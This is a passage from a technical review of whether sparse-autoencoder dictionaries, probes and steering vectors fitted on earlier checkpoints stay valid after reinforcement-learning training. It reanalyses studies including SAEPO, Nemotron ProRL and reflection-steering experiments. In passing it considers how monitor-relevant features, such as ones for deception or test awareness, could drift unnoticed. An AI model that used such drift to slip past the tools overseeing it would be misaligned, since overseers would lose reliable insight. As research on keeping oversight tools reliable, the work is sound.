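$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0),$$

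where $T$ is the last checkpoint. A positive $\Delta_f$ means that RL strengthened the feature. The average can hide a change in what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on the algebra half of the prompts and 0 on the geometry half, and training reverses this. The average is 0.5 both times and the drift is zero, yet the feature's label is now wrong for every prompt.

The largest drift of any feature increased with depth, from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Nabi's activations also drifted most at the last layer, so a tool that reads a middle layer is probably exposed to less drift than one that reads a layer near the output.

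It is harder to say whether 0.060 is a large drift. Du and colleagues call a feature strongly active above 0.5, so a rise of 0.060 in the average could mean that 12% of prompts newly activate the feature at that strength. They also list the drifts of five individual features in three training runs. All 15 values exceed the supposed maximum of 0.060, ranging from 0.11 to 0.81 in size. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the increase with depth is safer to rely on than the absolute numbers.

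A second measure compares which features are active at all. By step 600, the active set had a Jaccard overlap of 0.716 with the original set, meaning that 71.6% of the features in either set were in both. If the two sets are the same size, about 83% of the original features remained, or roughly 27 of the 32 active per prompt. Du and colleagues describe the change as a turnover of about 28%, which overstates it.

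The strengthened features respond mostly to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of LaTeX formulas, and to arithmetic operators. The weakened ones respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting phrases. This pattern repeats only partly across training methods. When Du and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE and RLOO, two other policy-gradient algorithms, and with a stronger GRPO configuration, the rank correlation of drift across all features averaged 0.42. The lists of most-weakened features for GRPO and REINFORCE had a Jaccard overlap of 0.61, but the lists of most-strengthened features overlapped by only 0.28.

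Part of the drift resembles the effect of an ordinary prompt. Adding worked examples to the starting model's prompt shifted its features, and these shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the RL drift. This is mildly encouraging for old dictionaries, because an SAE trained on varied text from the starting model may already cover activations that prompting alone can produce.

Steering the starting model with the strengthened features at a dose of 10 brought its wrapper use to about the level of the RL-trained model, while steering with random directions did not. Lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper and counts any correct final answer, rose from 27.5% to 33.3% with steering, compared with 30.8% after RL. The published confidence intervals imply a test set of about 120 questions, so each figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and the differences could easily be noise.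 The steered model scored slightly higher than the RL-trained one on all three measures, which doesn't match Du and colleagues' summary that steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain.

The test supports a causal role for the layout directions, but it doesn't show that an old steering vector keeps working, because it applied the vectors to the starting model and took them from a dictionary trained mostly on later checkpoints.

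### Two thousand further steps

Training had plateaued because the learning rate was shrinking, so Du and colleagues restarted from the plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and wrapper use reached 98.3%. They interpret the rise in accuracy as a modest gain in reasoning on top of a large gain in formatting.

The starting point of that comparison is unclear. The text describes a continuation from the plateau, but the table labels the 0.300 row "base", and the row's other entries fit the untrained model. Wrapper use in that row is 10.8%, close to the starting model's 9.2% in the steering test and far from the 53.3% after the main run. The gain therefore probably covers both phases of training. It is also statistically weak, at 49 correct answers out of 120 instead of 36. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95%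 interval for the difference is about −1 to +23 points. A question-by-question comparison might narrow that interval, but the paper doesn't include one.

Du and colleagues report only accuracy and wrapper use for the continuation, not feature drift, active-set overlap or reconstruction error. Their feature measurements therefore end at step 600, just before a constant learning rate could have moved the features further.

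In another of their runs, after heavy training on an expanded set of MATH problems, the model's answers to training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to output little more than a tagged answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500 questions outside the training set, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the features it uses for arithmetic remained stable. Measuring drift only on the training prompts would probably have overstated how much the model had changed.

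Fixed-SAE Track offers limited evidence about old tools for two reasons. The first is that its dictionary was trained on data pooled from 13 checkpoints. If each contributed equally, only about 8% of the data came from the starting model, so the paper does not test a base-model dictionary on a later model.

The second limit is that the drift figures come from the last token of the prompt, before any of the reasoning that a monitor would often have to read. In chat-format prompts, that token is also usually the same piece of template, which leaves less variety for the SAE to encode. The features could have drifted much more, or much less, in the middle of a solution.

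### A web-text dictionary before and after 250 steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test of an old dictionary in *SAEPO*. They trained an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any RL and then kept it fixed. The SAE reads layer 21 and has 65,536 features, of which an average of 8 are active per token. Its training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and included no activations from the RL checkpoints or answers the model wrote during RL.

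Training also used the SAE. SAEPO is a variant of GRPO or GSPO that assigns different amounts of credit to different tokens in the same answer.

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a checker sorts them into right and wrong.
2. The SAE encodes every token of every answer.
3. Each token gets a score for how closely its features match tokens in the other right answers, minus how closely they match tokens in the wrong ones.
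4. The algorithm standardises this score to $\hat{S}_t$ and adds it to the usual advantage $A$, so that token $t$ receives $A + \alpha \hat{S}_t$, with $\alpha = 2$.

The run lasted 250 steps. Each step used 32 questions with eight answers each, for 64,000 answers in total, and mathematics answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 kept the model near its starting point. To check the SAE, Zhao and colleagues fed identical text to the model before and after RL and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction. They also counted how many of the 1,000 most frequently active features stayed in the top 1,000.

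| Text | Model | Reconstruction cosine | Top 1,000 features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before RL | 0.957 | – |
| Mathematics | After GRPO with SAEPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After GSPO with SAEPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Before RL | 0.952 | – |
| Code | After GRPO with SAEPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO with SAEPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

This is the best available evidence that a dictionary from a true base model can keep working after a short RL run. The text was identical, so the changes come from the model rather than from a different style of answer.

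The cosines understate the loss. If a reconstruction has cosine $c$ with the activation and is scaled to the best possible length, its squared error is $1 - c^2$ times the activation's squared length. For mathematics after GRPO, this fraction rises from about 8.4% to 13.1%, an increase of more than half. For code it rises only from about 9.4% to 10.7%. These conversions are approximate because the published cosines are averages over tokens. A high cosine is also easier to reach than a low FVU. If all activations share a large common component, a reconstruction that captures little else can still have a high cosine, so the cosine of 0.957 doesn't imply a better SAE than the one with an FVU of 0.52 in Fixed-SAE Track.

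The overlap figure covers only the 1,000 most common features, which are 1.5% of the dictionary. After GRPO on mathematics, 57 of them had dropped out of the top 1,000. A feature for deception or for awareness of being tested would rarely be active on mathematics solutions, so it would probably not be in the top 1,000. A feature can also remain equally frequent while responding to different tokens, as in the algebra and geometry example above. Zhao and colleagues did not re-examine the feature labels after training.

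They also did not run the same check on a model trained with plain GRPO, so the effect of using the SAE in the training signal is unknown. It is probably milder than in experiments that train a model directly against a probe. SAEPO treats the SAE scores as constants when it computes the update, so training can't raise a score by adjusting the activations directly and can only make the model more likely to write tokens that scored well. Using the SAE this way could still help preserve the features or distort them. Training a fresh SAE on the final checkpoint would show whether the extra error comes from an outdated dictionary or from activations that have become harder to encode.

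The method's success is indirect evidence that the features kept some of their meaning. Over three random seeds, SAEPO with GRPO averaged 39.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for plain GRPO. But most of the benefit came early, while the SAE was newest. In a comparison by training time, SAEPO's training accuracy rose from 15.8% after one hour to 28.1% after three, but only to 28.7% after 5.66 hours. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues inserted errors into solutions and confirmed that the scores fall when a step becomes wrong, but they used answers from the model before RL.

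Zhao and colleagues also trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps. At 64 answers per step, these runs also used 64,000 answers in total, so they involved no more training despite having more steps. The SAEs for these models started with lower reconstruction cosines, 0.799 and 0.847, and the paper has no measurements of them after RL.

### A binding probe over 2,400 steps

The longest of the three runs is Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, which has public checkpoints up to step 2,400. In this run, Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen binding probe lost 15 percentage points, and refitting it recovered about half of the loss. They also tested how well the model itself matches tasks to entities. With ten tasks in the prompt, the model's own recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe's accuracy showed no trend.

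If the refitted probe really held steady, RL on programming made the model worse at giving the right task without removing that task from its activations. Steering the model towards the probe's answer recovered part of the lost recall, which is consistent with this. This would be another case where a representation stayed intact but its link to behaviour changed, and a developer who used the probe to judge how reliably the model keeps track of tasks would come to overestimate that reliability.

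However, this analysis has only five checkpoints, with 300 trials. Ravulapalli and Chadha look for trends with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently values rise or fall. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five values rise or fall throughout, so a perfect order has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping one pair of neighbouring checkpoints raises the p-value to 10/120, or 0.083. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test can therefore detect a trend only if all five values are in perfect order.

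Sampling noise easily disturbs that order. At an accuracy of about 80%, a score based on 300 test trials has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. A straight-line fit uses more of the information than a rank test, but even with five evenly spaced checkpoints, accuracy would have to fall by a total of about 8 points for the fit to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Setting aside trials to train the probe would shrink the test set and increase the required fall.

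A decline of 7 points could therefore go unnoticed, and the refitted probe did lose that much in the comparison with the frozen probe (p = 0.012). That comparison apparently used seven checkpoints rather than five, because the frozen probe's p-value was 0.0004, which is impossible with five checkpoints but matches a perfect ordering of seven (2/5,040). The two findings on the refitted probe need not conflict, since failing to detect a trend across five checkpoints is weak evidence of stability.

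The 8-point drop in recall is also statistically borderline, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 16 points if the trials at different checkpoints are independent. Five checkpoints are enough to detect a large, steady change over 2,400 steps, but not to distinguish a small decline from noise. Because the gaps between them average about 600 steps, they could also miss a probe that fails for a while and then recovers. Outside researchers can't yet reduce these uncertainties by reanalysing the results, because the public release lacks the raw data and the script that produced the per-step numbers.

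For a tool fitted on a true base model, an earlier stage of training may also matter more than RL. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B after each stage of its post-training. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about level through preference training and the final RL stage. The model's own errors fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after preference training and 48 after RL. The experiment didn't include a frozen probe, so it shows when the information became easier to read, but not when a probe fitted on the base model would have failed.

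### Probes carried through pretraining

Probes have also been tested across pretraining, which involves far more updates than these RL runs. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and applied them unchanged to later ones. The probes predict from a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. The aim was to replace slow benchmark runs during training, not to monitor safety.

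The probe that transferred best is a small transformer that takes in the hidden states of every layer, so it is much more complex than a linear probe. A second type of probe uses LoRA to learn adjustments to the model's own weight matrices. The table gives AUCs averaged over six benchmarks.

| Probe | Fitted at step | AUC on its own checkpoint | AUC on the final checkpoint | AUC of the latest probe on the final checkpoint |
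|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Olmo-3-7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| Small transformer, Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| LoRA, Olmo-3-7B | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 |

On Olmo-3-7B, the small-transformer probe lost about 0.01 of AUC over more than a million updates, and its scores fluctuated in between without a clear trend. On Apertus-8B, the same type of probe fell to its lowest score, 0.716, at the next checkpoint, then partly recovered. The LoRA probe declined fairly steadily, which Liu and colleagues attribute to changes in the weights that its adjustments were meant for. The same pretraining run thus produced a flat curve for one tool and a falling curve for another, so a drift curve measured with one tool may not apply to others.

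These results don't show that ordinary linear probes survive pretraining, because the linear probes in this study reached an AUC of only 0.581 on the checkpoint they were fitted on, which left little to transfer. The pretraining steps are also not comparable with RL steps, and the earliest Olmo checkpoint had already been trained for 200,000 steps. Representations can change a great deal before that point. In Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model pretrained for 143,000 steps in total, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy of refitted binding probes rose from 0.261 to 0.972.

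Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between hidden states and correct answers is an "invariant property" of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the same questions remain hard throughout training. A probe can learn to recognise hard questions from their wording, and this will help it rank questions at any later checkpoint, however much the model's representations have changed. A classifier that sees only the text would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

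Another of its experiments points to the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to every weight. At the higher noise level, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe's AUC hardly changed because it still ranked questions about as well as before. A developer who tracked only AUC would therefore have missed that the probe greatly overestimated how many questions the damaged model would get right.

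### Saturating, linear or undetermined

Feature amplification in Fixed-SAE Track appears to saturate. About 86% of it had happened by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, whereas steady growth over the 600 steps would have reached 8% by then. The declining learning rate alone doesn't explain why so much of it happened early. If the cosine schedule falls from its peak to zero by the end of training, the first 50 steps account for only about 17% of the summed learning rate.

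But the 86% is a share of the total amplification at step 600, and nobody knows whether amplification had stopped by then. Wrapper use rose from 53% at the end of the main run to 98% after the 2,000-step continuation. The layout features that helped produce the wrapper may well have strengthened further during the continuation, which would lower the share completed by step 50. The second measure, the overlap between the active features and the original set, also looks less like a plateau because it kept decreasing up to the last checkpoint. Du and colleagues call the drift gradual, which describes the overlap better than the amplification.

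For the SAE in *SAEPO*, there is no curve to judge. Two measurements, at steps 0 and 250, are compatible with any shape.

The frozen Olmo probe provides the most direct evidence of continuing loss. Its score had a rank correlation of −1 with training steps, so every checkpoint scored lower than the one before. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the shape of the decline. The table shows three invented curves that fall throughout, from 0.864 to 0.714 at step 2,400, assuming that was the probe's last checkpoint.

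| Shape of the decline (invented) | Step 600 | Step 1,200 | Step 2,400 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.239 |
| Proportional to the square root of steps | 0.789 | 0.758 | 0.714 | 0.558 |
| Levelling off, with a time constant of 600 steps | 0.767 | 0.732 | 0.714 | 0.711 |

All three curves fit the reported endpoints and rank correlation. At step 10,000, one leaves the probe almost as accurate as it was at step 2,400, and another brings it close to the guessing rate of at most 16.7%. Halfway through the observed run, the linear and square-root curves are only 3 points apart, little more than the standard error of a score based on 300 trials. The seven individual scores might rule out the fastest levelling-off, but they would probably not distinguish a linear decline from one that slows gradually.

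## Steering vectors applied after prolonged multi-task RL

The Olmo run trained a model only to write programs. In its ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, NVIDIA trained a smaller model on five kinds of task and released it as Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. Other researchers later steered this model with a vector taken from its starting model, which tests whether a frozen tool still works after long and varied RL.

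### Eight runs with resets

NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning text. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the training set held about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 instruction-following prompts. NVIDIA scored mathematics and science answers as right or wrong and allowed partial credit on the other tasks, for instance for the share of tests a program passed. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, 1/400 of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 H100 chips, or roughly three weeks.

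The number of steps is less clear. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives 3,000 steps for the second version of the model. This is more plausible than the "hundreds of thousands of steps" of stable training reported in *Scaling Up RL*, since 200,000 steps in three weeks would leave only nine seconds for each. In the published settings, each round of sampling produces 16 answers to each of 256 questions and is followed by four weight updates. If a step means one such round, and the second version kept these settings, 3,000 steps come to 12,000 updates and about 12 million answers. The SAEPO run, by comparison, used 64,000 answers.

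NVIDIA divided the training into eight consecutive runs. The first covered every kind of task except instruction following and ended when validation scores became unstable. The third added instruction following and stopped when the model began to repeat its answers without ending them, so the next two penalised answers that did not end properly. Runs six and seven doubled the number of answers per question to 32. The last run raised the length limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

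Between some of these runs, the team performed what it calls a hard reset.

1. A stage runs into trouble. The growing KL penalty shrinks the updates, the KL value jumps or validation scores fall. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply.
2. The team copies the current weights into the reference model, which returns the penalty to zero.
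3. It also clears the optimiser's state. The optimiser, AdamW, scales each update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. NVIDIA gives no separate reason for clearing them, but after an unstable period these averages would still reflect it.
4. Training resumes, often with new data or settings. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the reset itself.

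A short calculation shows why the total divergence can keep growing although every stage has a penalty. If a stage trains all the way to the optimum of its penalised objective, the new policy is

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{i-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Applying this $n$ times with the same reward gives $\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta}$. That is the policy a single stage would reach with a coefficient of $\beta/n$, so each reset weakens the tie to the starting model.

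The table uses one hypothetical question that the starting model answers correctly 0.1% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.43, each stage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten.

| Stage | Chance of a right answer | KL from the latest reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.55 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 0.39 | 5.98 |

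A training log would contain only the third column. The four values in that column add up to about 1.1, less than a fifth of the distance from the starting model, because KL divergences between successive stages don't sum to the total divergence. Real stages stop well short of the optimum, so these numbers don't estimate how far the Nemotron model moved. To measure that, a developer would have to keep the original weights and compare the trained model with them.

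### Whether long RL extends what a model can solve

The ProRL paper claims that long training does more than make a model reliable. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, summarise this as the claim that RL can explore and fill new regions of the solution space over time. If so, a tool fitted on the starting model may later be applied to some reasoning that was absent from the data used to fit it.

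Researchers test such claims with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does is $1-(1-p)^k$. A question that the model answers correctly only once in 1,000 attempts on average ($p = 0.001$) therefore has a 64% chance of counting as solved at $k = 1{,}024$.

Short RL runs reduce the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 450 steps. On held-out competition problems, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The researchers leave open whether much longer training would let the RL model overtake its starting model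 with many attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on NVIDIA's own models in *The Invisible Leash*. Four of the researchers had also co-written the ProRL paper. They gave 3,404 questions to the starting model and to the second Nemotron version, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Nemotron solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, while the starting model solved 175 that Nemotron missed. Many of the gains from RL were in reliability. On one hard graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a few other kinds of puzzle, Nemotron kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts.

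The ratio of 48 questions gained to 175 lost makes RL look worse at finding solutions than it was. The starting model had already solved 2,563 questions, which left only 841 to gain. The Nemotron model lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. On mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. Coverage shrank overall, largely because the starting model had solved far more questions than it had missed.

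*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) avoided this imbalance by testing only on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Of 115 such problems, the first Nemotron version solved 9 and the second 11. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other developers trained from the same starting model with RL on mathematics, solved 6. These counts may overstate the new abilities, because if the unchanged starting model had a 0.05% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts. The benchmark also takes some of its problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, which NVIDIA used for training.

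Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides with a theory in which coverage first shrinks and later expands. For a single token $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$ and advantage $A(v)$, they derive an expected change in its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v) - \sum_{u \neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $\pi(v)$ at the front means that a rare token hardly changes, however good it is, so training first strengthens good tokens that are already common. Once these are close to certain, their own updates shrink, and a better but rarer token can gain ground on the occasions when the model samples it. The theory covers one token at a time and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also fits the Nemotron models only partly. The second version gained more questions than the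 first (48 against 36), as one would expect from a later phase of expansion, but it also lost more (175 against 163).

*BroRL* attributes the limit to the number of answers sampled per question rather than the length of training. A token with a 1% probability has an 85% chance of never appearing in 16 samples, but only a 0.6% chance in 512. With 16 answers per question, the second Nemotron version stopped improving after 3,000 steps and then got worse, but it improved again with 512. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still treats lost coverage as an open problem and argues that ordinary RL can use or lose the correct solutions in a model's starting distribution but cannot add to them.

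However, RL can change a model a great deal without helping it solve anything new, and that change may matter for frozen tools. Wu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4, using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On 2024 competition questions that neither model could solve, perplexity rose from 8.8 before RL to 14.9 afterwards. This is a large shift, equivalent to a fall of about 0.53 in average log-probability per token. Perplexity measures only a model's outputs, so a steering vector's effect has to be tested directly.

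### Building the reflection vector

Reasoning models often pause to check or reconsider a step, and this reflection sometimes wastes much of their answer. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a vector that suppresses this habit. They extended SEAL, an earlier method that finds reflection by searching for keywords.

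1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solves 100 training problems from MATH. The researchers split its reasoning into paragraphs and record the activation at the first token of each one, at layer 20 of 28.
2. Paragraphs with words such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively" count as reflection, and the rest as ordinary work. This yields 541 reflection points.
3. From the text before each reflection point, the model writes ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens. The point survives only if at least eight of them show reflection again.
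4. For each problem, the researchers subtract the mean activation of the ordinary paragraphs from that of the surviving reflection points.
5. They remove the part of each difference that lies along four directions associated with the content of the questions, average the results and scale the average to length 1.
6. During generation, they add the vector with a coefficient of −100 at paragraph boundaries in the model's reasoning. The minus sign pushes the model away from reflection.

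Only 36 of the 541 points passed the filter. At 292 of the 541, the model did not reflect in any of the ten continuations, so the keyword had marked either incidental wording or a decision to reflect that the model rarely repeats.

Zhuang and colleagues explain the benefit of filtering with a simple model of the activation at a reflection point $b$:

$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu(c_b) + \epsilon_b.$$

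Here $\delta$ is the reflection direction, $z_b$ is 1 if the model has committed to reflecting and 0 otherwise, $\mu(c_b)$ depends on the content, and $\epsilon_b$ is noise. If the content terms cancel, the difference of means is $\bar{p}\,\delta$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of reflection. Filtering raises $\bar{p}$ from 0.167 for all 541 points to about 0.9 for the 36 that remain, which makes the signal 5.4 times as strong. But if the noise is independent across points, averaging over fewer points also makes the noise almost four times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of only about 1.4.

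Filtering nevertheless improved accuracy. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 42.6% with the SEAL vector and 49.6% with the filtered vector. Five vectors built from random sets of 36 points averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from which points the researchers kept. They chose the threshold of eight in ten using MATH-500 itself, so the filtered vector's scores are probably slightly too high.

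### The same vector on two RL-trained models

Zhuang and colleagues then applied the vector, unchanged, to a Nemotron model and to DeepScaleR-1.5B, limiting answers to 4,096 tokens. Both models were trained from the model that supplied the vector, so the experiment tests whether the vector still works after further training. Zhuang and colleagues describe it more loosely, as transfer between models with the same architecture and similar training data.

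| Model | Accuracy without steering | SEAL vector | Filtered vector | Gain from filtered vector | Reflection keywords per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% | 17.6 points | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% | 15.4 points | 76.9 → 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 8.6 points | 35.1 → 14.5 |

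(The paper's abstract gives gains of 5 and 6 points for the two RL-trained models because it compares the filtered vector with SEAL rather than with no steering.)

After RL, the vector still cut reflection by about half or more and raised accuracy in both models, at the strength chosen for the source model. This is encouraging for reusing steering vectors after long RL runs.

The limit on answer length makes the size of the gains harder to interpret. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches 4,096 tokens has no final answer to score, so anything that shortens its reasoning can raise accuracy. Suppose a model would solve 85% of questions with unlimited space, but a quarter of its answers are cut off regardless of difficulty. It scores 64%. If steering reduces the cut-offs to 7% of answers, the score rises to 79%, even though the model reasons no better.

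The results at the two length limits suggest that this effect is large. Steering the source model with the filtered vector raised accuracy by 32.2 points at a limit of 1,024 tokens, but by only 17.6 points at 4,096. The limit may also hide much of the improvement from RL. In NVIDIA's tests, which allowed 32,000 tokens, the Nemotron model beat its starting model by an average of 14.7 points on mathematics, compared with 5.4 points here without steering. The benchmarks differ, but the Nemotron model also wrote the longest answers of the three models, so the limit probably affected it most.

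Average length doesn't fully explain the accuracy gain, though. Prompting the source model to reflect less shortened its answers to 1,116 words, almost the same as SEAL's 1,103. Yet accuracy rose by 6.4 points with the prompt and 12.6 with the vector. The text removed by the vector may be less useful than the text removed by the prompt, or the vector may shorten the longest answers more. The share of answers that reached the limit would help distinguish these explanations, and a test at 32,000 tokens would show whether any gain remains without that limit.

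### Comparing the two RL-trained models

Whether the old vector works less well after more RL depends on the measure. Steering raised accuracy by 15.4 points on the Nemotron model, which had the longer and more varied training, and by 8.6 points on DeepScaleR, the opposite of what one would expect if more RL gradually weakened the vector. But steering removed 73% of the reflection keywords in the source model, 59% in DeepScaleR and 48% in the Nemotron model. By percentage removed, the vector was weakest on the model with the most RL, although it removed more keywords there in absolute terms.

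The accuracy gain from suppressing reflection also depends on how much the model reflects without steering. The unsteered Nemotron model used reflection keywords about twice as often as its starting model, while unsteered DeepScaleR used them slightly less often. Even a moderately effective vector can produce a large gain in a model that reflects too much for its token limit.

Random variation could also account for the difference. Each accuracy comes from one pass over 500 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains is about −1 to +14 points. The models also differ in training data and algorithms, not only in the amount of RL, and the researchers don't specify which Nemotron version they used. With these limitations, a comparison of two models can't establish a trend in either direction.

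The comparison would have been more informative if Zhuang and colleagues had also extracted a new vector from each RL-trained model. Without one, they could not report the cosine between the old and new directions or estimate how much better a refitted vector would have worked. Sinii and colleagues did include a comparison of this kind in their transfer experiments. Repeating the extraction would take little compute, since it required 100 solved problems and 5,410 short continuations on the source model.

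The steering coefficient also needs testing on the new models. On the source model, accuracy kept rising as the coefficient approached −100, the strongest value in the published tests, so the best value there may be stronger still. The researchers used −100 on both RL-trained models without trying other values. If RL enlarged the activations, the same coefficient would have a weaker relative effect, which could explain the smaller relative drop in the Nemotron model's keywords without any rotation. The researchers also didn't try random vectors of the same length on these models, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction. Direction clearly mattered on the source model, where SEAL vectors with positive coefficients of 20 or more lowered accuracy.

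This was also an easier test than transferring a tool from a true base model, because the vector came from a model that had already learned to write long chains of thought through distillation, and RL then built on that behaviour. A direction can have no visible effect in a base model but a strong one after distillation, as happened with the backtracking vector, so much of the change that matters for reflection may have happened before NVIDIA's training began.

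Finally, reflection is only one behaviour, and mathematical RL exercises it constantly. A model that checks its work thousands of times during training may keep using the same internal mechanisms to do so. Tasks that reward only correct answers don't reinforce the mechanisms behind refusal or honesty in this way, and the experiment didn't test vectors for such behaviours.

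## Agentic RL and frontier training budgets

NVIDIA's model had received about 16,000 GPU-hours of RL before the steering test. Developers now train some models for much longer than that, and they increasingly reward models for acting through software as well as for answering questions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), for example, reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on how RL performance grows with compute. Those hours were split among many models, so the relevant figure for drift is the most that any one model received, which was 100,000 GPU-hours.

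### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. It used six times as many GPU-hours as the second Nemotron version, on newer chips, but only about two and a half times as many steps. The number of answers it used is uncertain because the paper lists the run's batch size as 2,048 prompts, while the paper's default batch size counts answers. The total is about 15 million answers if the 2,048 are answers, and about 240 million if they are prompts with 16 answers each. Another run used 50,000 GPU-hours to train Llama 4 Scout for 7,100 steps. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components.

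Before RL, the model went through supervised fine-tuning on about 32 billion tokens, so a tool built on the base model would have to keep working after that stage too. The RL stage used no KL penalty and a constant learning rate. It skipped questions whose sampled answers all scored the same and dropped questions once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. These filters keep a learning signal in late batches, so late steps probably change the model more than they would in a run where most questions had become easy.

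Khatri and colleagues describe progress with a sigmoid curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the average share of correct answers after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. They fit and test the curve as follows.

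1. Set aside 1,000 questions. Every 100 steps, sample 16 answers to each and record the average pass rate.
2. Discard roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.
3. Try many combinations of $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, find the best $B$ for each, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error.
4. Extend the curve to a larger budget, continue training, and compare.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave $A = 0.645$ and $B = 1.70$, and the second half of the run followed the extended curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually answer everything correctly. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the method predicts the ceiling reliably.

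### Why the curve does not cover activations

Checkpoints with very different internal states can have the same pass rate. If every update also rotated the residual stream slightly without affecting the outputs, the pass rate would follow the same sigmoid, but the accuracy of a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint would fall towards chance.

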